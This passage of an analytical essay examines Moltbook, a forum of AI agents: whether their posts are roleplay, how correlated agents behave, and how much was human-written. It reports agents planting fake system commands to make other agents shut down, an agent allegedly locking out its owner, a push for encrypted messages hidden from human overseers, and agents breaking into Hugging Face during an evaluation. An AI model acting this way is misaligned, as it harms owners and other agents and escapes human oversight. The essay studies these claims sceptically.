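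Moltbook clearly met the second condition, and Tabarrok's examples show how far it met the others. He reproduces a post by an agent that had gained remote control of its owner's Android phone, with a link to a set-up guide. Another agent that follows the guide gains an ability without having to work out the method, as Tabarrok's theory requires. However, the longest post he reproduces praises an encrypted messaging service called ClaudeConnect and tells readers, "This isn't a pitch". A network can spread advertisements as easily as discoveries, and Tabarrok offers no evidence that discoveries spread more readily on Moltbook and none for the claim of "much faster".

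Ross Douthat worried that moderately able AIs could radicalise one another and work up to an attempted "Skynet collaboration". This scenario requires less intelligence, since the attempt need not succeed and no AI in the group would have to be clever enough to plan it alone.

There is some evidence that discussion pushes agents towards extremes. Yang and colleagues had 196 agents discuss whether a writer should risk attempting a great novel or keep producing ordinary ones. The agents started with instructions to favour caution. The researchers asked for their advice repeatedly over 80 steps, and another model judged it increasingly more cautious than their first answers. The drift was stronger in a version of the model without its safety training. Fadaei and colleagues also found that agents' language on Chirper moved towards that of the accounts they followed, in how masculine or feminine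 it sounded.

Neither result comes close to Skynet. In the first experiment, the agents that radicalized became more and more insistent that a novelist should take no chances. The researchers also compared the agents with their own earlier answers, so some of the drift might have come from answering the same question repeatedly, even without discussion. Douthat's scenario also requires agents to act together on their hardened opinions. His only evidence for that step was the posts, which the roleplay view can explain.

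The essayist Freddie deBoer objects to the whole genre in *The Machine God's Existence Would Insist Upon Itself, Wouldn't It?* Responding to a Douthat column headlined "Pay More Attention to AI", he argues that if AI changes human life forever, nobody will have to be persuaded that it has happened. This is a fair reply to someone who claims that the change has already come, but a poor one to a claim about early signs, which by definition come before the change is obvious.

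### What 150,000 agents add

Suppose that scale is what matters. How much do 150,000 agents know or think of that 1,000 would not?

Statisticians have a standard way to approach this, which they developed for surveys. If a pollster interviews 1,000 people who all live in the same few streets, the answers tell her less than 1,000 answers from all over the country, because neighbours tend to resemble each other. The formula for the equivalent number of independent answers is

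effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of people, or agents, and ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between the answers of any two of them. With ρ at 0 the agents err independently and the effective number is n. With ρ at 1 they all give the same answer and the effective number is 1.

The formula comes from the reliability of an average. If each answer has variance σ², the average of n independent answers has variance σ²/n. When every pair of answers has correlation ρ, this variance is multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Dividing n by that factor gives the number of independent answers whose average would be equally reliable.

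For 150,000 agents and a correlation of 0.05, the calculation is 150,000 ÷ (1 + 149,999 × 0.05), or 150,000 ÷ 7,501, which is about 20. The 0.05 is an assumption, and the table shows how much the result changes with it.

| Agents | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 11 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 19.6 | 5.0 |
| 150,000 | 100 | 20.0 | 5.0 |

The effective number of independent agents can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their judgements, however many agents join. At a correlation of 0.05, going from the simulated town's 25 agents to 1,000 nearly doubles the effective number, but going from 1,000 to 150,000 adds less than half an agent to it.

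The correlation on Moltbook was plausibly at least this high, since most of the agents seem to have run on one model. In Marginal Revolution's *My Free Press column on Moltbook* (2026), Tyler Cowen, Tabarrok's co-author, cites measurements by Rohit Krishnan, who found that the agents kept returning to the same few subjects and repeated themselves and each other with small variations. A small share of the bots also did a large share of the talking. These findings don't give a value for ρ, but they suggest that the 150,000 agents did not behave like separate minds.

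Karpathy's reply, that each agent had its own context and data, is a good one. An agent that reads its owner's invoices has information that no other copy of the model has. The formula concerns many judgements of the same question, so it doesn't count such information. Some evidence also suggests that bigger populations help. When Yang and colleagues raised the number of agents in OASIS from 196 to about 10,000, the opinions of the same 196 core users became more varied, and another model rated them more helpful. The ratings rose again at about 100,000. OASIS gave its users different ages, personalities and professions, which may have kept the correlation between them low.

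The formula also treats the group's answer as an average, but sometimes a group needs only one member to get something right. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of 20 independent answers will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 150,000 answers with a correlation of 0.05 will be about 4.4 above it. A bell curve is unreliable that far into its tail, but it is right that larger populations have an advantage. To use that advantage, someone has to recognise the best answer. This is fairly easy when the answer is a program that can be tested or a proof that a computer can check. Moltbook relied on votes, which had put cryptocurrency promoters at the top by its first Saturday.

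The formula also doesn't apply to labour. If 150,000 agents each work for ten minutes a day, they put in 25,000 hours, even if they all think alike. Copies of one competent programmer can fix 150,000 separate bugs, and copies of one competent hacker can try to break into 150,000 computers. A network with few distinct ideas may still do an enormous amount of work, so the formula weakens Tabarrok's claim about intelligence much more than Karpathy's about security.

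### When copies move together

Correlation may also make agents that share a model more dangerous than a varied crowd, because they can act together without negotiating. Human conspirators have to find each other, agree on a plan and keep it secret. Copies that respond to the same situation in the same way can skip these steps, and they send no messages that anyone could intercept.

Suppose each of 150,000 agents has a 5% chance of obeying some malicious instruction. On average 7,500 will obey, whatever the correlation between them. If the agents decide independently, the standard deviation is about 84, so the number will almost always be within a couple of hundred of that average. A correlation of 0.05 multiplies the variance by 7,501, the same factor that reduced the crowd's wisdom to that of 20 agents, and raises the standard deviation to about 7,300. Hardly any agents would obey on many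 occasions, but on some, tens of thousands would obey at once.

Elia Zaitsev, chief technology officer of the security firm CrowdStrike, made a similar point to Kantrowitz without the statistics. He said a single flawed instruction or poisoned prompt "can propagate across a swarm in seconds". Herding among agents can also get stronger as the group grows. Yang and colleagues showed agents false posts, some of which started with a single dislike. The dislike made no difference in a group of 100 agents, but in a group of 10,000 the agents disagreed noticeably more with the disliked posts, in this case correctly.

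Still, coordination takes much more than doing the same thing at once, because most serious projects need people to do different things in the right order. Identical agents with identical inputs will all choose the same role. To divide the work, they need some difference between them, such as a number, a separate task or a message from another agent. Moltbook's agents had plenty of differences and a place to leave messages, but few shared tasks. The roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that organised themselves in July 2026 had a shared task as well.

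Uniformity also helps the defenders. If one instruction can hijack every copy of a model, the developer may be able to protect every copy with one change, provided the developer learns of the problem in time and the owners install the new version. A population of 150,000 different models would be harder to hijack all at once, but also much harder to repair.

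## The case that roleplay with real effects counts as real

The roleplay view and the preview view disagree about whether the agents mean what they write. Scott Alexander thinks people can make a lot of progress without settling that. On 2 February 2026, when Moltbook was less than a week old, he wrote in Astral Codex Ten that nobody may ever learn whether AIs are conscious or "really" care about anything. He proposed checking instead whether a post has real causes and real effects.

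### Causes and effects

A post has a real cause if the agent is in the state it describes. Alexander imagines an agent complaining that its owner makes it work on a cryptocurrency site, which it hates. An outsider could check whether the agent is working on such a site. A harder check is whether agents complain more when a project is annoying, for example because it has many bugs or an owner who keeps changing his mind. This comparison matters because an agent that complains about every job will sometimes be right by accident.

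Even an agent's claim to hate something can be partly judged by its effects. The day after an agent complains about crypto, its owner might tell it to make money and suggest either another crypto site or an online shop. If agents that have complained about crypto tend to pick the shop, Alexander would call them annoyed and leave the question of whether they feel anything to philosophers.

A post has a real effect if it changes something outside the forum. Alexander imagines an agent religion that forbids the use of tools on the Sabbath. If its followers obeyed in their ordinary work, a programmer who had sent his agent to Moltbook for fun would find his project stalled one day a week. Agents that complain about losing their memories might also build memory software that people could attach to other agents. As a side question, Alexander asks whether the agents can change the forum itself,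 for instance by organising against spammers.

Alexander's main illustration is a man who plays a barbarian warlord at a Renaissance fair. At each moment the man asks himself what a real barbarian would do, and he plays the part so faithfully that he recruits a horde, pillages the local bank, defeats the police, overthrows the mayor and kills everyone who opposes him. The harm to the town is the same whether or not he is playing a part, and Alexander doubts that there is any fact left about whether he is "merely" roleplaying.

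Alexander connects the example to the simulator theory of Janus, the pseudonymous researcher behind Act I. In Alexander's summary, a language model is pretending in everything it does. When someone asks ChatGPT about pasta, it plays a helpful assistant, and the user gets a recipe. A model that pretends to write a program so well that the program compiles and works has written the program. If that is right, a chatbot's most useful work is roleplay as much as its manifestos are, so the manifestos can't be dismissed just because they are roleplay.

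The theory is most convincing for things made of text. A good enough imitation of a recipe or a program is a real recipe or program. But a horde consists of followers, and writing "my followers are many" doesn't produce any. Most of what alarmed people about Moltbook (the movements, plots and secret alliances) is like the horde in that describing it isn't enough to create it.

Moltbook's agents also differ from the barbarian in that parts of their script are true. In his first tour of the site for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that the agents were in some sense "playing themselves". The man at the fair has never sacked a city, but an agent that plays an AI assistant with an owner, a task and a bad memory usually has all three. The test of causes is a way to find out which parts of the script are true.

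### Small things that passed

Alexander could check a few posts. One agent described an experience involving a tweet, and he found the tweet. His own agent told him that a post about the gap between sessions had struck a chord because the agent was in the middle of debugging files for a mod he was making. The debugging was real, but he couldn't check whether the post had struck a chord.

Alexander also found a few effects. Ainun Najib, an Indonesian whose agent gave prayer reminders, tweeted that it had met another Indonesian's agent on the site and made an introduction. Another agent offered a dollar in cryptocurrency to any agent that reviewed a product and posted about it, and at least one seems to have done so and collected the money. Alexander was willing to believe that this happened without human help.

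The only evidence for other effects is an agent's own account. Hindustan Times' *AI agents, Moltys, on Moltbook are reacting to humans* quotes a post urging agents to build useful things overnight without asking permission. One agent replied that it was "stealing this" and that its owner had just approved a nightly routine. If this is true, a post on the forum changed what a program did on somebody's computer, which is the sort of effect Alexander was looking for. But agents on Moltbook often made up stories about their owners, and the article does not confirm this one.

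The agents did badly on the side question. A few noticed the spam and proposed vague remedies, and nothing came of them.

### Crustafarianism

The lobster religion was a more ambitious candidate. Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, traces it to a post from the evening of 29 January, which announced that the Church of Molt was open and had 63 seats left for prophets. An agent called Memeothy was the First Prophet, and the other 63 seats soon filled. Prophets could add verses to the scripture. Memeothy's owner, who posts as rk, wrote on X that he had given his agent access to Moltbook and "woke up to 43 prophets" (reproduced in ForkLog's *Artificial Intelligence Forms Lobster-Themed ‘Cult’*). He said the agent designed the faith, wrote the theology and built the church's website while he slept.

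The church has five tenets, which the Russian magazine article Afisha Daily's *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов* lists with short explanations. In English they come out roughly as follows:

| Tenet | What it asks of an agent |
|---|---|
| Memory is sacred | Look after saved data as a lobster looks after its shell |
| The shell is mutable | Change deliberately, through rebirth |
| Serve without subservience | Work with people as a partner |
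| The heartbeat is prayer | Check in regularly |
| Context is consciousness | Keep up a self by keeping records |

The doctrine does have causes in the agents' situation. The agents depend on saved files, and "heartbeat" is OpenClaw's name for the timer that wakes them. But a human comedian who knew how OpenClaw works could have written the same five lines, so their fit with the agents' situation is weak evidence of who wrote them.

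Effects are harder to find, partly because the tenets are so easy to follow. An OpenClaw agent already saves notes and wakes on a schedule, so it will keep the first and fourth tenets whether or not it has heard of the church, and its obedience isn't evidence that the church influenced it. Alexander's imaginary Sabbath was a better test because the believer would have to give something up to keep it.

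Joining the church had the clearest effect. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that the church's install command rewrote an agent's persona and memory files. The agent relies on those files in all its work, so this counts as a change outside the forum, though it was more like installing a program than being persuaded. The paper also found that a single agent wrote most of the posts about the religion, with some organic activity around it, and that no such idea spread very successfully on the site.

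Other counts also make the church look small. *Agents in the Wild* (2026), which covers 27,269 agents, found 153 posts and 51 subscribers in the church's forum. It treats the religion as having arisen spontaneously. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) is more careful. It reports that clusters of posts full of phrases like "infinite context, eternal prompt, amen" appeared within days of the launch, but leaves open whether they came from the owners' prompts, some coordination among the agents, or both.

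Ning Li thinks a person was behind the religion. The founding account posted at irregular times, which he takes as a sign of human prompting. The religion's share of posts also fell from 0.51% to 0.18% after the site's shutdown in early February. Neither fact is decisive, because timing is an indirect measure of who is in control and a fad among agents would have faded too.

### The strike of 1 March

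The planned strike was a much cleaner test, because Alexander said in advance what would change his mind. An agent called DialecticalBot had been trying to start a Marxist movement, and other agents began to discuss whether AIs could strike at all, since they are under human control and it isn't clear in what sense they exist when they aren't working. Another agent, ClaudeAlliance, proposed that agents instead strike against the companies that sell access to models, by switching to open-source models for 24 hours.

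They provisionally chose 1 March for a strike. Two other agents offered to join, and an accidental outage encouraged all three because it showed that work could stop. Their demands were vague, and Alexander couldn't see how even willing humans would bargain with them. But he wrote that a real strike on that date, "even a small one", would shift him towards calling Moltbook interestingly real.

Nobody seems to have reported a strike. Three agents could have changed models for a day without anyone noticing, so the lack of reports doesn't prove that none happened. But a strike that no customer, owner or model provider notices has failed at its main purpose and would hardly have met Alexander's condition.

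Later that month many agents did face a switch to open models, because of a supplier's decision about access rather than agent politics. On 27 March Hugging Face, which hosts open models, posted *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026). The post said that Anthropic was limiting its Pro and Max subscribers' use of Claude on open agent platforms, and explained how to move an agent to another model. Any owner who followed the instructions did roughly what ClaudeAlliance had asked for, and for longer than 24 hours.

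### "Not too real yet"

After looking through the forum at length, Alexander's verdict was "not too real yet". He thought the typical agent was following a prompt along the lines of "write something interesting" and doing it well. Agents had founded religions, political movements and mafias, but after three days the site was "a graveyard of abandoned projects". Most projects had attracted only their founder, and some had got one or two other agents to say they would help. Alexander argued that the barbarian would be real if he could gather a horde, which he can't.

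*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found that Moltbook has many of the statistical regularities of human forums, but a forum can have a lifelike mix of popular and ignored posts even if its agents never finish a project.

Alexander explained the graveyard by the agents' time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes in half its attempts, measured by how long a skilled human would need. Most of the agents used Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon he put at four hours. In four hours a person could think up a religion and write its manifesto, but couldn't build it into a living faith.

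A simple model shows how steep the drop is. If a fatal mistake is equally likely in every hour of work, and nobody corrects it, then

chance of finishing = 0.5^(length of task ÷ time horizon)

| Hours of skilled human work | Four-hour horizon | Sixteen-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% |
| 8 | 25% | 71% |
| 24 | 1.6% | 35% |
| 40 | 0.1% | 18% |

An agent with a four-hour horizon will usually finish a manifesto but almost never a week's work. In practice, agents don't make mistakes at a steady rate, so the exact percentages are not very reliable, but the pattern fits what Alexander saw.

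The model above also casts doubt on Alexander's explanation for the projects that outlived the first days. Crustafarianism and Emergence kept going, with dozens or hundreds of adherents, and an agent called Eudaemon_0 became obsessed with an Islamic distinction between sincerity and showing off, which it had picked up from the prayer-reminder agent. Alexander suspected that an owner had guided such projects, that a fixed prompt kept telling the agent to continue, or that some unusual software kept the idea in its input. He said that he had no conclusive evidence and was doubting rk's word. But if agents start a thousand projects that each need 24 hours of work, the model leaves about 16 survivors by luck. On a site with tens of thousands of agents, a few projects could therefore last without a human secretly guiding them.

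### Will longer horizons make it real?

Alexander expected the failure to be temporary. He wrote that time horizons double every five months, so a swarm that was 95% fake might become 90% fake, then 80%, and eventually not fake at all. Agents that fail to carry out strikes today might succeed in a few years. At his rate, a four-hour horizon would grow to 160 hours, or one working month, in a little over two years.

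Time horizons have since grown at least as fast as Alexander assumed. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, publishes the standard figures. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put Opus 4.5 at about 5 hours 20 minutes. A correction in March lowered recent models' values by up to 20%, so his figure of four hours was close. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the newest models may have much longer horizons than it can accurately measure.

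In a footnote, Alexander mentions another reason to treat these numbers with care. They come from a particular set of mostly software tasks, which doesn't include founding a religion, and people disagree about how well they apply to anything outside that set.

A deeper difficulty is that the strike required only a few minutes of work, due in a month. An agent can record the date in its notes or scheduled tasks. Human institutions survive in much the same way, through calendars, written rules and people paid to turn up, so nobody has to keep the whole project in mind. The strike's organisers mainly lacked members and a reason for anyone to join, and a longer time horizon wouldn't provide either. Alexander's suspicion about fixed prompts fits this explanation, because a line such as "keep working on the church" in a persona file may do more to sustain a church than several doublings of the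 time horizon.

Longer horizons confirm one premise of his forecast, but not the forecast itself. To test the forecast, someone would have to revisit the forum once newer models are using it and count the projects that lasted more than a week.

Alexander thought it more likely that someone at a leading AI company would get spooked and cut off OpenClaw's access, or retrain Claude not to play such games. Anthropic's restriction in March resembles the cutoff he described, but it applied only to certain subscribers, and nothing in Hugging Face's notice links it to fear of anything on Moltbook.

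### Mowshowitz and the value of an early warning

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Welcome to Moltbook* that most of what happened was real, meaning that it was done by agents and not by people pretending to be agents. The more viral a post was, the more likely it was that someone had engineered or faked it, but he thought most of the fakes closely resembled things agents were really doing elsewhere. This is compatible with Alexander's verdict, because Alexander was asking whether any of it led to anything. If an agent writes a call to revolution without human help and forgets about it by its next visit, Alexander can call the revolution fake even though the post is real in Mowshowitz's sense.

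Little of it surprised Mowshowitz, because anyone who knew Janus's work had already seen stranger things. He was mainly surprised by how boring and clichéd most of the posts were. When he looked on 31 January, the second-highest post on the site was a test message with no comments.

He still valued the episode as an experiment and a warning. It took place in public, mostly in English, while the agents could do little damage, and he expected that damage to fall almost entirely on people who had recklessly handed over their files and passwords. It also reached people whom years of argument had failed to reach. Kantrowitz also saw the site as a warning that a more serious version might escape human control. Alexander hoped the companies would let the agents continue, so that people could see them act weird while they were still easy to shut down.

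This is a reasonable case for letting a small experiment run, but it holds only if the harm stays small and is limited to the volunteers. Forum spam and worthless coins harm people who never installed OpenClaw. And if people remember the first alarm as a hoax, they may be slower to believe the second.

### Whose effects are they?

The obvious weakness of Alexander's test is that people produce effects too. An agent called Shellraiser declared itself king and received 316,416 upvotes, which was more than the number of agents who could vote. A coin in its honour then reached a supposed market value of $4.35 million. Alexander doubted the figure, but if even a fraction of that money was real, the post affected the outside world more than anything else he described. He was also sure that a human had orchestrated the whole campaign, and concluded that he could learn nothing about AI behaviour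 from it.

Gambling makes this worse. While Mowshowitz was writing, a prediction market gave a 64% chance that a Moltbook agent would sue a human by the end of February. A post on X announced that one had already sued in North Carolina, demanding $100. A lawsuit would be a strong example of a real effect, but some of the people betting on whether an agent will sue have a reason to file the papers on its behalf.

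Alexander acknowledged that if owners were telling their agents to start a religion or organise a strike, the result was "just order execution" and not even an interesting pretence. An effect therefore counts as the agents' own only if they were not simply carrying out their owners' instructions, and checking that requires the prompts. He searched X for them and found only a handful, mostly variations on "go viral" or "be crazy".

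Effects can also be real and still have nothing to do with a takeoff. Two of Alexander's examples would slow things down, since agents keeping a Sabbath without tools would lose a day's work each week, and agents on strike would refuse to work. Either would be strong evidence that agents can act together on a belief, which would matter to anyone worried about disorder or loss of control, but neither would bring better AI systems any sooner. By contrast, agents that wrote software to improve other agents' memory would raise the capability of the population that produced the improvement, which is a small feedback loop of the kind Good described. Alexander found agents proposing such tools, though many of them were apparently advertising their owners' products.

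A lack of effects doesn't show that the agents are harmless. An agent whose plot fails may be only playing a part, or it may mean to carry out the plot and lack the skill, and the result would look the same. Alexander's theory was that the agents' fake plotting would turn into real plotting if they became more competent. He didn't know whether their safety training would then stop them, or whether telling them "you are a lobster" had already put them in a situation that the training didn't cover. Agents with a four-hour horizon and no particular task could not settle the question. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026, as METR reported the following month, had both a task and the skill to affect something outside their own conversation.

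## How much of Moltbook was written by people

Under Alexander's test, an effect counts as an agent's own only if nobody ordered it, so applying the test requires knowing who was behind a post. Moltbook shows a post's account name, time and text, but these don't reveal the owner's role in it.

Take a post that calls on agents to stop obeying their owners. It could have reached the site in four ways.

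| What the owner did | What the post shows about agents |
|---|---|
| Told the agent to post whatever it liked | The model tends to write this, given its persona file and what it has just read |
| Set the topic | The model is willing to write about this, though the owner chose the subject |
| Dictated the text | The agent passes such a text on without refusing |
| Sent the post to the site without using an agent | Nothing |

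In practice there is no sharp line between these. "Go viral", one of the few prompts that owners have admitted to using, leaves the topic open but gives the agent a reason to pick a shocking one. A persona file can determine a post's theme weeks before the agent writes it.

An agent whose owner gives it complete freedom still takes instructions from Moltbook. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) describes how the agent downloads a checklist from the site's server on each scheduled visit and works through it, checking the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. Whoever edits that checklist can change what every agent does. The researchers compared 41 archived copies of the site's pages and found that agents responded at once to a new hard limit, but ignored advice such as "upvote good posts" until it became a step in the checklist. The site's skill file also suggested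 topics for discussion, including "AI/agent life". An agent that writes about being an agent may be following that suggestion, although Li found that only 1.4% of posts matched the wording he searched for under that heading.

### Accounts, owners and active agents

By the first Thursday in February, Moltbook claimed more than 1.6 million agents, according to Fortune. That total is unreliable because nothing limited how many accounts one person could open. One security researcher reported registering about 500,000 accounts with a single agent.

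The cloud security company Wiz examined the site's open database on 31 January and found 1.5 million registered agents and about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 agents each (*Hacking Moltbook*). A few people using loops to register agents can produce an average like that even if nearly everyone else has one agent. If the total included all of the researcher's 500,000 accounts, they made up a third of it, and the average without them is 59.

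The ratio of agents to owners is very different among agents that wrote something. In the 7 February version of his study, Li counted 22,020 active agents and 18,651 owner accounts on X, or about 1.2 agents per owner. Most of the 1.5 million agents had evidently never written anything. The number of people involved could be well below 18,651, because one person can have several X accounts. About 31% of the owner accounts had no followers, and 31% of the agents had names that came in batches, such as the 167 called coalition_node.

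| What the count covers | Date | Number | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 31 January | 1.5 million | Wiz |
| Owners of registered agents | 31 January | About 17,000 | Wiz |
| Agents that had posted or commented | 10 February | 55,932 | Li |
| Agents that had posted | 9 March | 120,811 | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
| Registered agents | 6 June | 2,895,874 | Moltbook's front page |
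| "Human-verified" agents | 6 June | 206,839 | Moltbook's front page |

A "human-verified" agent is one whose account a person has claimed. In June, about 7% of registered agents were verified. Verification doesn't show who writes an agent's posts. A verified agent may never post, and if it does, its owner may have written every word.

### Did anyone check that the posters were AIs?

Wiz found no mechanism on Moltbook that could tell an AI from a person with a script. Reece Rogers, a journalist at Wired, reported on 3 February that he had got in by copying the commands that agents use. The reverse CAPTCHA that Moltbook added later that month is easy to get around.

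Before 1 February an intruder could also use somebody else's agent. The open database held the access keys of every account and let anyone rewrite existing posts, which Wiz tested by changing the text of a live post. Moltbook's first repair didn't prevent this rewriting, which remained possible until 00:44 UTC on 1 February. Wiz doesn't report that anyone planted a famous post this way, but many of the famous posts date from the days when it was possible.

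Even verification through X could fail. A Moltbook account called Grok, after the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted about its love for Musk, and the real Grok account on X had verified the account. Scott Alexander reported on Astral Codex Ten that a person later admitted to arranging this with "an exploit". He guessed that asking the chatbot to repeat the verification message might have been enough.

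### Telling people from timers

Ning Li of Tsinghua University in Beijing tried to get around these problems by looking at when agents posted. An OpenClaw agent wakes on a schedule, while a person prompts it whenever he feels like it. Scheduled posts should therefore come at regular intervals, and prompted ones should not. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, or CoV:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts ÷ average gap

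An agent whose posts are 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours apart has a CoV of about 0.2. If the gaps are 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours, the average is still 4 hours but the CoV is about 1.5. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1 as human-influenced. He left out comments because a mention may prompt an agent to comment outside its schedule.

His data ran to 10 February and included 226,938 posts. He could score only the 9,838 agents with at least five posts. Of these, 15.3% were regular enough to count as autonomous, 54.8% counted as human-influenced, and 29.9% fell in between. These percentages exclude the other 46,094 agents, or 82% of those active, which posted too little to classify. The human-influenced group is therefore slightly less than 10% of all active agents.

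The method's main weakness is the step from "irregular" to "human". As Li describes it, an agent decides on each visit whether to post. Imagine one that wakes exactly every four hours, with nobody interfering, and posts with probability p each time. The gaps between its posts average 1/p visits, with a standard deviation of √(1 − p)/p, so

CoV = √(1 − p)

If this agent posts on one visit in four, its CoV is 0.87 and it is classed as ambiguous. To be classed as autonomous, it would have to post on more than three visits in four. An agent that posts more when the feed is interesting, or whose owner switches the computer off at night, can easily have a CoV above 1. Li acknowledges that uneven interest and technical trouble could make an agent post irregularly.

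The regular group is also odd, because its median member posted 11.3 times a day, or about every two hours, while Li's method assumes at least four hours between visits. These agents can't have been following that schedule. Some may have visited more often, since Zerhoudi and colleagues describe visits every 30 minutes, and others may have been simple scripts. Regular timing suggests that a timer sent the posts, but a person could still have written them.

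### The outage

Li tested his classification using Moltbook's shutdown after the security breach. When the site came back on 3 February, every agent needed a new access key from its owner. Owners who prompted their agents by hand would notice the problem quickly, while agents left to run by themselves would stay offline until somebody remembered them. Irregular agents should therefore have returned first. Li reports that they did, making up 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours, against 36.9% overall.

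Most of the study depends on this result, because the associations found by the other checks disappeared between versions. On 7 February Li reported that irregular posters were more likely to have throwaway owner accounts and promotional content. In the 12 February version, which used more data and a stricter rule for inclusion, neither was related to timing. The reported human-influenced share also rose from 36.8% to 54.8% between the two versions, which Li attributes to the longer period and to leaving out comments.

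The outage also distorts the measure it is supposed to test. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours except during a 44-hour shutdown. With 20 gaps of four hours and one of 44, its average gap is 5.9 hours, the standard deviation is 8.5 hours and the CoV is 1.4. The method would class this agent as human-influenced, even though it posted on a fixed schedule whenever the site was up. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second, but mentions no correction for the shutdown. Nearly all agents that posted before the outage and came back soon after it would have a similarly long gap, whoever was in charge of them. This could explain much of the 87.7%.

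Some of Li's other figures fit this suspicion. When he recalculated the scores within windows of a few days, the autonomous share was 47.9% just after the restart and 39.3% from 7 to 10 February. Neither window contains the outage, and both shares are far above 15.3%. But a short window can make an agent look steadier than it is, so 40% isn't a reliable estimate either. The share for the days before the shutdown was only 9.2%, which the outage gap doesn't explain. Perhaps owners were experimenting because Moltbook was new.

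The paper also has plainer errors. It states first that human-operated agents came back before the others, and elsewhere that scheduled agents resumed before people re-engaged. The times it gives for the shutdown, 31 January at 17:35 and 3 February at 13:25, are about 68 hours apart, not 44. A start on 1 February, the date in the introduction, would make it about 44. Li discloses that he did the work in under three weeks, relied heavily on AI tools and may have left errors. He also had no posts of known authorship to test the method on. Logs shared by a few dozen agent owners would be more useful for this than another 100,000 timestamps.

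### The origins of the viral themes

Li also looked for the first post on each of six themes that made the news. Irregular posters were the first to write about consciousness and the lobster religion, and the first to promote cryptocurrency. The first anti-human post came from an agent in the ambiguous group. The first authors to write about secret languages and "my human" had posted too little to classify.

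From this he concludes that no viral phenomenon came from a clearly autonomous agent. That is correct by his measure, but only 15.3% of the agents with a score were clearly autonomous. If the four classifiable originators had been drawn at random from all the agents with a score, there would have been a 51% chance (0.847⁴) that none of them was autonomous, so the result is weak evidence.

The first post to use a word also may not have started the craze for it. The keywords for consciousness included "existence" and "awareness", and the earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li thought the post was too sophisticated for an untrained system to have written, but the agents on Moltbook ran on some of the most capable models available.

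Li's second argument is that the themes faded after the restart, when owners had to reconnect their agents. Anti-human posts fell about sevenfold, from 0.43% of the total to 0.06%, so Li counts them as probably human-seeded. The drop is suggestive, but posts about "my human" also fell almost fourfold, more than posts about consciousness or the lobster religion, and Li traces that phrase to the site's own instructions. A theme could therefore fall sharply even if no owner had pushed it.

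### The encryption campaign

For a few famous posts, there is better evidence than timing. Eudaemon_0, one of the best-known agents on the site, campaigned for agents to use encrypted messages that humans watching the feed could not read. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that the agent's owner had built the app it recommended. This reassured him, and he thought the story was less about AI rebellion than "excessive AI loyalty", possibly with some direct control by the owner.

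The owner clearly had something to gain, but it isn't clear how the campaign started. He may have dictated the posts or ordered the agent to advertise. Or the agent may have been working on the app every day, so that its notes were full of encrypted messaging and it brought the subject up unprompted. This last possibility would be quite interesting, because the agent would have turned its owner's product into a cause without being told to. But all three would produce the same posts, and none requires an agent that wants privacy for itself.

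### The agent that locked out its owner

The "save the environment" agent is harder to judge. Its comments were public, and many of them contained fake system commands meant to trick other agents into switching themselves off. But only its owner, whom Astral Codex Ten calls Waldemar, can say what he told the agent, whether it thought of the campaign by itself, and whether it really locked him out of his accounts.

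Alexander didn't believe him. He asked who would give an agent such a prompt, argued that the behaviour was far beyond the intelligence and initiative of any other agent of its kind, and called it performance art. His point about the prompt is weak, since other owners had apparently told their agents to be pirates and rabbis. The comparison with other agents is a better reason for doubt, although anyone who reasoned this way would also reject the first real case of any new behaviour.

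The persona file, a log of the agent's commands, and password-change notices from online services would settle most of this. Without them, the story shows that someone's agent spammed a forum, but not that it resisted shutdown.

### Faked screenshots

Some of the best-known posts never existed. Platformer lists two fake screenshots. One seemed to show an agent publishing its owner's credit card details, and the other showed a test that asked visitors to prove they were bots by clicking 10,000 times in less than a second. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, traced the viral screenshots about private communication.

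Checking a screenshot against Moltbook can show that a post was made up, but not that a person told an agent what to write. Many people made this check, or waited for someone else to make it, and treated any post that was on the site as the agent's own words.

### Too many comments to type

It would be just as wrong to conclude that people wrote most of Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 6.7 million comments from the first 40 days. At 30 seconds each, typing them would take about 56,000 hours, or 28 years of full-time work. The median wait for a post's first comment was 55 seconds. On the busiest day, agents left 2.2 million comments, or about 130 for each owner Wiz had found.

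Alexander made the argument from volume and speed in Astral Codex Ten when Moltbook was two days old. His own agent's comments resembled all the others, which also showed that agents could write this material without a person dictating it.

But a person can direct comments without typing them. Li found that four accounts had written 131,399 comments, 32% of all those he had collected by 5 February, and had written almost all of them on that day. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. He inferred that one person ran all four accounts with a script, though the comments were more varied than he expected from a single source.

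The volume of ordinary comments also doesn't show that agents came up with the famous posts themselves. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people dictated only 1% of posts, but that those were 100 times as likely to go viral because people have a good sense of what other people will share. Dictated posts would then make up about half of the viral ones (1 ÷ 1.99). Alexander could therefore be right that agents wrote nearly everything, and Li could still be right to suspect the posts that everyone saw.

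### Which famous posts count as evidence?

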